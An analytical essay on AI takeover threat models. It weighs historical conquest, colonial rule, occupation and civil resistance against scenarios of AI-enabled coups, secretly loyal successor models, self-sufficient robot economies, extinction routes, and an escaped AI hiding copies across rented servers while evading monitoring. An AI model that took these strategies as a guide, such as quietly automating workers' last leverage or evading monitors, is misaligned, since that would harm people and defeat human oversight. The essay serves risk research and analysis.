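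The same commenter asked why nobody has ever conquered the whole world, if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another participant had found that large premodern empires rarely got much beyond 60 million people by conquest, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Kokotajlo agreed that some things get harder as an empire grows. Messages take longer, people speak more languages, and the rulers' side loses cohesion as its enemies become weaker and more distant. The limit isn't fixed, since India and China each govern more than 1.4 billion people today. Fast communication and fluent translation would help an AI with the first two problems, but its human allies might still start to quarrel with it, or with one another, once they had no enemy left.

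The sample also leaves out conquistadors who failed. When an audience member asked about them, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. With the two great American successes, that gives a success rate of 14% to 25%, though this rough count leaves out the smaller conquests. In one disastrous expedition, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513.

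A success rate of one in five would still be alarming if many AI systems attempted a takeover. But governments today would hear about a failed attempt within hours, and people would be expecting the next one. The Incas, by contrast, apparently learned nothing from the fall of the Aztecs because the news never reached them.

Spain also did badly against people who had no emperor to capture. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central government, drove Spain out of its towns south of the Biobío River around 1600 and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. Capturing a ruler is useful only if people usually obey him, so this method would probably work better in a well-run state than in a weak one.

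### One administrator for 37,000 people

European governments later ruled most of Africa on the same principle, with few officials of their own. Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer, called these officials the "thin white line" in 1980. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counted barely 3,000 provincial and district administrators for nearly 90 million Africans in British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s. The last column of the table shows how many administrators the whole world would need at each colony's ratio.

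| Colony, about 1937 | Africans per European administrator | Administrators for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 | 1.4 million |
| Kenya | 18,697 | 430,000 |
| Uganda | 44,086 | 180,000 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 | 140,000 |
| Niger | 203,076 | 39,000 |
| All British colonies | 37,374 | 210,000 |
| All 33 colonies | 27,940 | 290,000 |

These numbers are far smaller than the 160 million guards that the military planners' rule implies, but the two aren't directly comparable because Richens leaves out soldiers, police and technical staff. The ratios also depend heavily on who counts as an official. Earlier writers, including Kirk-Greene, gave a ratio of about 35,000 to one for the Belgian Congo, but they omitted 412 European agents. Including those agents lowers the ratio to about 15,000 to one.

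The administrators could be so few because Africans did most of the governing. In northern Nigeria the British placed themselves above the existing emirs, who continued to run courts and collect taxes. This worked best where people already obeyed a central ruler. Where villages made decisions in councils, officials often appointed a chief. People in southeastern Nigeria called these men "warrant chiefs" because their authority came from a British warrant. In 1929 tens of thousands of women there rose up against the chiefs and a rumoured tax on women, and colonial forces killed about 50 of them. The British then reorganised local government in the region.

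Ruling through chiefs also limited what colonial governments could do. The French tolerated slavery, and even slave trading, after they conquered West Africa, because they needed the cooperation of the elites who profited from it. Attempts to let individuals buy and sell land conflicted with customary law, which officials had promised to respect. Since a claim based on custom could win a court case, people had good reason to invent customs. An official in Ghana complained that inventing ancient traditions had become a "rural industry".

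Richens finds that more closely administered colonies grew faster after independence, especially where politics had been decentralised before colonial rule. He thinks that thin administration led people to put their effort into competing for land and political influence. The evidence is a correlation across about 30 countries, and something else about the closely administered places may have helped them grow. Still, it suggests that a ruler who wants production as well as quiet faces a trade-off, because indirect rule needs very few officials but can leave the ruler with a poorer economy to draw on.

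### Getting work out of an industrial country

Colonial Africa was mostly rural, and an AI would care more about places with factories. The political scientist Peter Liberman studied such places in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). His cases include Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, where the workers at first refused to cooperate. Liberman concludes that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit from taking a modern country, although many scholars believed that nationalism had made this unprofitable. His reason is that industrial societies are unusually vulnerable to coercion. A factory worker in a city depends on wages and food shops, and can't easily hide in the forest. The occupier also takes over working police files, banks and telephone exchanges.

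Occupied France shows how much a conqueror can get from local officials who keep doing their jobs. Its payments to Germany in 1943 came to more than a third of its national income. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days, for deportation to Nazi camps. Germany had far too few police in France to do this alone. When German police tried to arrest Denmark's Jews in 1943, the Danish police gave them little help, and more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden.

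The occupier's hold on such officials depends on what they expect to happen next. In 1989 most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell within a few months, once it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Soviet control had lasted more than 40 years, and the local police forces were still large and well armed when it ended. An AI that ruled through human officials could likewise stay in control for decades and then lose several countries within months if people came to believe it could no longer punish them.

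Liberman's evidence considerably weakens premise 3 for rich countries, at least over a few years. It may apply less well to the most advanced industries, because an occupier can measure a mine's coal output much more easily than it can tell whether an engineer at a chip plant is really trying to solve a problem.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

All of these rulers needed many people to go along with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual automation could end that need without anyone intending it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a leader could end it on purpose, by replacing soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems loyal to one person.

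In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal. Kokotajlo describes the existing constitution as the Schelling point for these expectations. Robots that obeyed a single commander would follow orders regardless of what others were likely to do. The commander would not have to automate the whole army, either. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other units from intervening.

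Such loyalty might come about without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of an AI company might also instruct its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until robots that had passed every military security test were ready to act on his orders.

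Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Even 1 billion would be one copy for every eight people on Earth, whereas British colonies in Africa had one administrator for every 37,000. An AI ruler could assign each chief, clerk and constable a supervisor that would speak the local language and check every entry in the accounts.

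That would make theft and false reports much harder, but it would not necessarily give the ruler the officials' authority. People obeyed a Nigerian emir because of religion, habit and family ties, and a supervisor would not gain their obedience by reading all his letters. To do without the emir, an AI would need some other way to make people comply, such as robots that could act as police.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Forethought about the basic danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that autocracies are limited because they need humans to carry out orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. An autocracy that used AI would have no such limit. The French police in 1942 and the Iranian forces in January 2026 suggest that people's reluctance was never a very dependable protection. But the Danish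 police show that it sometimes works, and replacing people with obedient machines would remove it.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its AI model Claude should behave, proposes a remedy. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In effect, Anthropic is trying to restore an agent who may disobey to the chain of command. The constitution and the essay aren't independent evidence, because Amodei runs the company that wrote the constitution.

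This remedy is meant for human dictators and would do less against a misaligned AI that gave orders to copies of itself, because the copies would share whatever flaws its training had produced. It could help if the army's robots ran on a different company's AI, whose training had gone better. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

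A human coup could also be the start of an AI takeover. Forethought warns that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on misaligned systems. The coup might well succeed for a while, and then the AI systems would take power. The leader would have helped the AI as Tlaxcala helped Cortés, although Spain treated the Tlaxcalans favourably afterwards.

### Whether copies would be loyal to one another

A misaligned AI that used copies of itself as officials would have agents who shared its goals, which no king has had. This would probably remove the most common kinds of disloyalty, because a copy has no family to enrich or farm to return to.

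Copies with the same goals can still want incompatible outcomes, though. If two copies both want the world to have as many computers as possible, they have no reason to care which of them runs the factory. But if training has given each copy the goal of finishing its own task, and both need the same computers, they are like identical twins who both want the last seat on a plane. A copy with this second kind of goal might accept computing time as a bribe. Nobody knows which kind of goal a misaligned AI would have, and it might have a mixture of the two.

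Copies would also have different experiences. After two years, a copy managing a port and a copy putting down a rebellion might draw opposite conclusions about how to treat people. Human allies with the same aims often quarrel over methods, and the copies could too, although they could share their records and argue much faster than a cabinet can.

Copies of an AI would have a better way of checking on one another than any human government has. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. A computer can turn a file of weights into a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the numbers, so copies could compare codes to check that they were still identical. But the check depends on the machine that runs it, and engineers who had captured a data centre could make that machine send the right code while it ran an altered model. A copy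 with the right weights might also be working from false information or following somebody else's instructions.

Another risk with identical agents is that they may all fail together. Suppose 1,000 human officers each have a 1% chance of joining a rebellion this year and decide independently. About ten will rebel, and the other 990 can probably stop them. If 1,000 identical AI copies face the same situation and all respond the same way, a 1% chance of rebellion means a 1% chance that all of them rebel and a 99% chance that none do. In practice the contrast would be less stark, because officers imitate one another and copies would face different situations. But an argument or a hidden flaw that turned one copy against its ruler could still turn thousands of them on the same day.

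### Whether an AI could trust its successor

Copies alone may not be enough, because an AI that stopped improving could lose to a rival that kept improving. A more capable successor would probably need new training, which could give it goals the AI didn't intend, just as the AI's own training gave it goals its developers never intended. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem and builds a successor that serves its interests. Forethought's chain of secret loyalties also depends on each generation passing its loyalties on intact.

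Even a high success rate may not be enough over many generations. If each new system has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that ten in a row will do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If each generation of AI systems has a 99% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them do is about 90% over 10 generations and 37% over 100. This calculation treats the risk as constant, but later systems might be much better at avoiding it. Their goals might also change slightly with each generation, without any single generation clearly rebelling.

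If humans fail to give an AI the goals they want, it would be somewhat surprising if that AI succeeded with its own successor. The AI might have advantages. It could be a better researcher than any human, and it could run experiments on copies of itself. It would also have only its own goals to pass on, whereas people disagree about what an AI should value. But those goals might be a tangle of habits left over from training, which the AI could not describe precisely. If it was still working inside an AI company, it would also have to do the research secretly while people and other AI systems checked its work.

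An AI that doubted it could do this would have several unattractive choices. It could build the successor anyway and accept the risk. It could help humans slow down AI development, which would protect it from being replaced but also give them more time to discover that it was misaligned. Or it could escape from the company's computers and try to take over with the abilities it already had. It would then need human allies and officials for longer, because it would not have a more capable successor to design machines to replace them.

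## Whether an AI could do without the people it cannot govern

The difficulty of governing people matters much less to an AI once it stops depending on them. An AI that needs human workers has to secure their cooperation by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Suppose the people of one valley refuse to obey an AI that controls the rest of their country. If they run the dam that powers its data centres, the AI has to win them over, force them to work or find other people who understand the dam. If they only herd goats, it can leave them alone without losing anything.

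### Power as other people's obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of power around this dependence in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power consists of what other people do for him. Sharp traced it to six sources: people's belief that they ought to obey, the number of people who help the ruler, their skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs, the material resources he controls, and his ability to punish. All six depend on other people. Even a dictator who rules by terror needs jailers, and the jailers need someone to cook their food and repair the locks. If enough people stop cooperating, and keep refusing when the ruler punishes them, he loses his power.

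The theory fits sudden collapses such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, but it does less to explain why people so seldom withdraw their obedience. In a 1989 article, the social scientist Brian Martin objected that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects and pays too little attention to systems such as markets and bureaucracies, in which many people are partly both. A ruler may also not need the people who resist. Nazi Germany did not depend on the Jews it deported from Paris, so they could not have stopped the deportations by refusing to work, but the French police who arrested them might have.

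People usually read Sharp's theory as encouragement for the ruled, but it also serves as a list of what a ruler would have to automate to do without them. A ruler that got labour, skills and punishment from machines would have little need for people to believe they ought to obey, and people could not bring it down by refusing to cooperate.

### How often refusal works

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

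They expected nonviolent campaigns to win partly by persuading soldiers and police to disobey. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. But nonviolent methods did not make such defections significantly more likely. Defections occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so the rest must have won in other ways, for example because civil servants or business leaders stopped supporting the government.

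The 53% figure is probably too high for resistance in general because, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge, their data leave out campaigns that governments crushed early. Histories of insurgency similarly leave out plots that ended with a handful of arrests.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019 and found that 65% of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Violent campaigns have done even worse since 2010, at 8%. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the decline. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers have come to rely on demonstrations instead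 of strikes, and on social media, which can gather a crowd quickly but also lets the police see who is organising it. More than half of the recent campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

It may be hard to separate the effects of a movement's own actions from the effects of government repression. If the police can identify organisers from their messages and arrest them in the first week, the movement will stay small and will appear to have failed because of its size. An AI that ran the phone networks would be better placed to do this than any government in the data.

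An AI with robot police would also have no soldiers who might defect. Stephan and Chenoweth, citing the sociologist Johan Galtung, note that a movement may have less leverage over an opponent with a different language, religion or culture. An AI might differ more from the people it ruled than any foreign occupier has. Shaming it would probably achieve little unless it still needed people who could feel ashamed of what it did. Its opponents would have to rely mainly on refusing to work.

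### When a general strike would stop an AI

A general strike can defeat armed men quickly. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, and the city lost its water, gas, electricity and trams. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

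In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. The strike lasted until the liberation, but the blockade helped cause a famine that killed around 20,000 people that winter.

The Dutch strikers needed food more urgently than the Germans needed Dutch railwaymen. In the simplest case, a strike against a ruler works if

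- the ruler's stocks run out before the strikers' food does, and
- the ruler's stocks run out before it can replace the strikers.

Suppose coal miners strike against an AI whose data centres depend on a coal-fired power station. The station has enough coal for 40 days, the miners have food for 60, and training new miners takes 90, so the AI would lose power on day 40. But the strike would fail if the AI controlled the shops and could cut the miners' food supply to ten days, or if it had robots that could learn to mine in a month.

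In one respect, a strike might be more effective against an AI than against a human ruler. Kapp had to decide to give up, but electricity workers could switch off a data centre whether or not the AI agreed. They also would not need millions of people to join them. In February 2020, a strike by hospital workers in Hong Kong forced the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China, according to Chenoweth. However, workers must know there is something to strike against. If an AI has gained power through a company that pays well and an elected government, most of them will go to work as usual.

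Automation could remove the threat altogether. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which unionised robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work and become the main consumers and most of the voters. If the humans in that story went on strike, hardly anything would stop, and a boycott by them would barely reduce sales.

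### Self-sufficient AI

Even a strike by every human worker would fail against a self-sufficient AI population. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead. Robots would have to keep the power stations running and the buildings dry. For the population to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres for them.

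She stresses that an AI might take over the world while it still depended on people for physical work. But it would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would die too.

Later in 2026, Cotra debated how soon this could happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

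Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years earlier, he had seen small wheeled robots delivering lunch at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't. Waymo's software could handle 99% of driving situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take. Once someone has built a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

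### Hands, repairs and know-how

Lee doesn't think anyone has built that first robot yet. Dancing is fairly easy for a machine, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right amount of force, which the human hand judges using a great many touch sensors. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' brains. If so, AI progress could make existing robot bodies much more useful.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, offers some evidence for her side. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid hooks on a cable, with no sense of touch, so a clever enough controller can apparently do a lot with a crude hand. A factory built for robots could also avoid many delicate tasks by mounting tools directly on the robots' arms. Old buildings are harder, because a robot that has to reconnect a cable behind a pump must work in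 the space as it is.

Repair is a more serious obstacle. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Suppose each breakdown takes two days of another robot's work to fix, including the work of making the new motor. The share of all robot work that goes on repairs is then

2 ÷ 7 ≈ 29%.

If each robot breaks down after seven days of work and each repair takes seven days of work, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. If repairs take longer, the number of working robots shrinks. With one breakdown a year, a two-day repair would use up only about 0.5% of their work. A company can send broken robots to a factory staffed by people, so it can make money with robots that could never sustain themselves.

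Lee's other doubt concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that they have never had to write down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cegłowski made a similar point with his stranded Intel designers.

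Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, so the AI will already have much of the knowledge before anyone disappears. Future systems may also be good enough at learning to start badly, experiment and work out the rest. Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large, since chip plants have probably automated most of their routine tasks already and still need people to fix the machines. Cotra answered that AI companies want chips faster than the industry can expand, which gives chipmakers a strong reason to automate whatever is holding them back.

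Cotra seems right that chip plants will attract this effort. Her argument is weaker for the thousands of dull products that chip plants rely on, such as seals, filters and pump oil. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, raised this problem. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably learn many such manufacturing jobs at once, just as language models learned to write both essays and code from the same training. Robots have not yet learned physical work this way.

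### Thousands of people or tens of millions

An AI could escape most of its dependence on people without becoming fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. She asked Lee whether a future AI with millions of robots might need only a few thousand people.

He thought that was far too low and suggested tens of millions, though he wasn't sure of the number. Even if robots do 99% of every job, someone has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. Others have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors.

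How the AI could control the workers depends heavily on how many there are. The table assumes that it pays each worker $200,000 a year or posts 60 guards for every 1,000, the same ratio as the 30 soldiers in the imaginary village of 500.

| People the AI needs | Guards | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | $200 million |
| 10,000 | 600 | $2 billion |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | $20 billion |
| 1 million | 60,000 | $200 billion |
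| 50 million | 3 million | $10 trillion |

A large company could afford to pay 10,000 people this much, but paying 50 million would cost roughly a third of annual US GDP. The guards would also be less effective than the table suggests if the workers were spread across thousands of mines and substations. Cotra worries most about the top rows, where an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people and might get by with willing helpers or frightened captives.

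An AI might partly reduce its dependence on people by supplying the knowledge itself and using them only for manual work. Workers would wear a camera and an earpiece and follow the AI's instructions, much as they do in AI 2027's robot zones. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, it is the first of three stages, followed by robot factories and then nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale. According to the paper, AI-directed workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

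Instructing workers through earpieces would weaken a strike by making the strikers easier to replace. If only 200 people know how to run a chip plant, they can close it by refusing to work. But they would have to persuade the whole region to stay away if anyone with steady hands could do their jobs after a day of instructions. Cameras would also make it harder for a technician to leave a valve loose on purpose.

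Lee doubts that people would put up with such a life, and hopes they wouldn't. But warehouse workers have taken spoken instructions from a computer through a headset for many years, for ordinary wages. People might well accept this from an employer they had no particular reason to fear. It is less clear that they would keep accepting it from an AI that had seized power. If they refused, the AI would face the old problem of making unwilling people work.

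Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots' hands work, and Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. Cotra also wants somebody to map the whole process of making and running AI and count the people it needs each year. Humanoid shipments have grown quickly enough to count somewhat against Lee's view, but few of those robots have yet replaced any of the people Cotra wants counted.

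### A robot economy that copies itself

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human work. The estimate uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore aluminium smelting takes. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. In an economy without human workers, robots and chips are goods like any other, and the tables show what industries would have to produce to make more of everything.

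A simplified case shows how such an economy grows. Suppose 100 machines can build eight more machines a month, while two wear out. The number of machines rises by 6% a month, and after a year it has doubled:

1.06¹² ≈ 2.01.

Using the real tables for 402 industries in 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If half of the output went to people, the automated economy would still double every 20 months. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series that uses the same method, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time after allowing for cheaper equipment and different production methods.

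The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more of themselves. But these estimates assume that AI and robots can replace human labour, and Cotra and Lee disagree about when they will be able to. The tables record what a chip plant bought, but not whether a robot could have adjusted the machines instead of a person.

The change would also take time. Because the economy starts with so few robots, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four. Factories might hire more people during the boom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that people managed by AI systems will help build the first advanced general-purpose robots. An AI seeking independence from human workers might therefore need more of them at first.

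The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a possible limit on this that they call "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so even with an infinite amount of some tasks, output is still limited by the others. Binder replies that a few tasks robots can't do would not matter much for a long time. Suppose making a product takes 20 equally large tasks and robots learn 19 of them. All the workers can then move to the remaining task, and output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more people.

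This is a good answer to an economist who doubts that growth would speed up, but a poor one for an AI that doesn't trust its workers. If the workers refused to do the twentieth task, all production would stop, and each worker's refusal would halt 20 times as much production as before. Workers' leverage could therefore keep growing as automation spreads, then disappear once robots learn the last task. An AI that planned to turn on people would have a strong reason to automate that task quietly.

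### Keeping the power on

Critics of fast takeover stories also argue that an AI would at first depend on human workers to keep its chips running. Chips need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews. If most people died or stopped working, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI that attacked too early would wreck the industries it needed to survive. It would first have to automate a large part of the economy, which would give people time to notice.

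Some of these supply lines depend on very few places. Most of the high-purity quartz that the chip industry uses comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, the mines closed for about two weeks. Chip makers had stocks, and people soon reopened the mines. If those people had been dead, robots would have had to clear the roads, restore the power and repair the pumps before the stocks ran out.

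The best reply to this objection is that an AI could live on leftovers. Suppose it controls one computer, a solar panel that works without the grid, and two robots with competent hands. The robots take chips from abandoned houses and data centres, collect more solar panels, and build more robots from spare parts. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, the share still working after 20 years is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

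Starting with hundreds of millions of chips, an AI that runs on a few of them would have plenty for decades, and it could spend that time learning to make new ones. It might also choose a much simpler way of making chips than the industry uses today, since it would not have to compete on price.

This reply shows that an AI might not need to run the whole modern economy before it stopped needing people. But it relies on robots that can already wire up a solar panel and repair each other without help, which Lee thinks are a long way off. It also works best if nobody nearby is left alive, because anyone with a hammer could destroy two robots and a solar panel.

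Cotra and Forethought both consider machines that would need no long supply lines, such as microscopic ones that copy themselves from common materials. Cotra finds it hard to rule out that a superintelligence would develop these before it had enough ordinary robots. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find something like this eventually, but that it could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, although bacteria show that something like it is physically possible.

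### RAND's study of extinction

An AI that doesn't want to rule anyone might try to wipe out humanity instead. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by three RAND researchers in May 2025, examines whether it could. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They did not consider whether an AI would want to cause extinction.

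The RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction by pandemic. They concluded that deliberately heating the climate could be a true extinction threat, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them admitting that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. So the hypothesis did not fully hold, but Vermeer still thinks extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident.

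According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, and it matters because killing most people would not finish the job. A disaster that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave

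8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors,

and Vermeer writes that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Many would be in remote places, and others would cut themselves off as soon as they heard what was happening. The AI would have to find and reach them after the people who ran its power stations were dead. If 50 million people keep AI running today, and they died at the same rate as everyone else, 5,000 of them would be left.

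If an AI wants to kill people, the strongest form of the objection from state failure is that people scattered across difficult terrain are hard to reach, whether a ruler wants to tax them or kill them. But the AI would avoid most of the other problems of governing them, and it could search for centuries if its machines lasted that long.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, published a reply to *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control through such a surrender could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

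The reply is right that humanity could lose control of its future long before it was in danger of dying out, and that the RAND team set a much higher bar than takeover requires. The Dutch example is less convincing. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and the Dutch surrendered through a government and an army that could order soldiers to stop fighting. Surrender let Germany use the Dutch population, but Germany still had to govern it, and Dutch railway workers were still able to strike four years later.

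### Whether survivors could take power back

If 800,000 people survived, at the same rate everywhere, a city that once had a million people would have 100 left. They would have empty houses, tools and libraries, and nobody would tax them. Whether they could regain power would depend mostly on whether the AI could still sustain itself.

If an AI needed the people it could not govern, they would hardly have to fight it. The power would fail, the machines would stop, and the AI would no longer be in charge. The survivors' main problems would be food and disease. The RAND team warns that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so humanity might still die out.

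If the AI were self-sufficient, it would grow stronger much faster than the survivors. A population of 800,000 that grew by 2% a year, which is fast, would take about 230 years to reach 80 million. A robot economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years. The AI could also easily spot any factory that the survivors built to arm themselves.

A few survivors could still do damage, for example by setting fire to a solar farm. That would matter a great deal to an AI with one small refuge but very little to one with factories on every continent. An AI that needed nothing from the survivors' land could also stay away from it, leaving them free to live there but without any say over the rest of the world.

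The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, already live in something like this position. India claims the island but does not tax, count or police its inhabitants, who number perhaps a hundred, and it forbids outsiders to come near. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the police did not recover his body. By the tests political scientists apply to states, India has almost no control there, but the islanders have no influence over what India does and could not stop it from taking the island.

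## What changes if the AI holds no territory

Early in a takeover attempt, an AI could easily be the one hiding from people, whereas most comparisons with states make it the ruler and have people hide from it. An AI that had escaped onto other people's computers would hold no land, and governments would have to find and remove it. Governments are often bad at this when their enemies are human, as the United States was in Vietnam and Israel was in Gaza. Critics who cite such cases to show that an AI would struggle to rule people should also accept that people might struggle to get rid of an AI.

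### The AI as the insurgent

| | Human insurgents | An AI spread across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding places | Homes, forests, neighbouring countries | Rented servers, hacked computers, files on drives |
| Supplies | Food, weapons, money | Computing power, electricity, money |
| Recruits | People willing to risk their lives | Copies of itself, and people it pays or deceives |
| Outside support | Foreign governments | A government or company that won't unplug it, or doesn't know it is there |
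| Needed to survive | Some fighters the army can't find | One copy that somebody will run |
| Needed to win | Outlasting or defeating the government | Power that people cannot take back |

An escaped AI might be as hard to pick out as a guerrilla among civilians if it was a copy of a popular model. Millions of people could be using the same model for ordinary work, and checking the weights wouldn't distinguish the escaped copy from the others. Engineers would have to look at what each copy was doing.

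A government searching for the AI might still miss it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the system missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic was monitoring its own AI, whereas a government would have to search machines that belonged to strangers, some of them abroad.

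In other ways, computers are easier to search and clear than villages. An engineer can copy a hard drive in an afternoon, while soldiers may have to protect a villager for months before she tells them what she knows. Wiping an infected computer also doesn't leave a grieving family that wants revenge, as killing an insurgent can.

How well an AI could hide depends on how much computing power it uses. Suppose a server with eight high-end chips draws 10 kilowatts and can run 50 copies of the AI, and each chip rents for $2 an hour.

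| Copies | Servers | Power | Similar demand | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 kilowatts | 8 American homes | $140,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 megawatts | 8,000 American homes | $140 million |
| 50 million | 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 10 large nuclear reactors | $140 billion |

United Nations monitors estimated in 2021 that the Taliban took in $300 million to $1.6 billion a year. Even the lower amount would be enough to rent about 2,000 of these servers. An AI could spread them among many companies under different names, but nobody could hide a million of them for long.

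Guerrilla leaders have to persuade each recruit, while an AI can copy itself in minutes if it has a computer for the copy to run on. This makes a partial defeat much less useful. Suppose an AI hides 1,000 copies, and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one. They will miss about ten, and their chance of finding every copy is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

Ten surviving guerrillas are hardly an insurgency, but ten surviving copies of an AI could number more than 1,000 again within a week if they doubled every day and could get the computers. But searchers would learn more from a captured copy than from a captured guerrilla, because they could run it thousands of times to see how the other copies were likely to behave.

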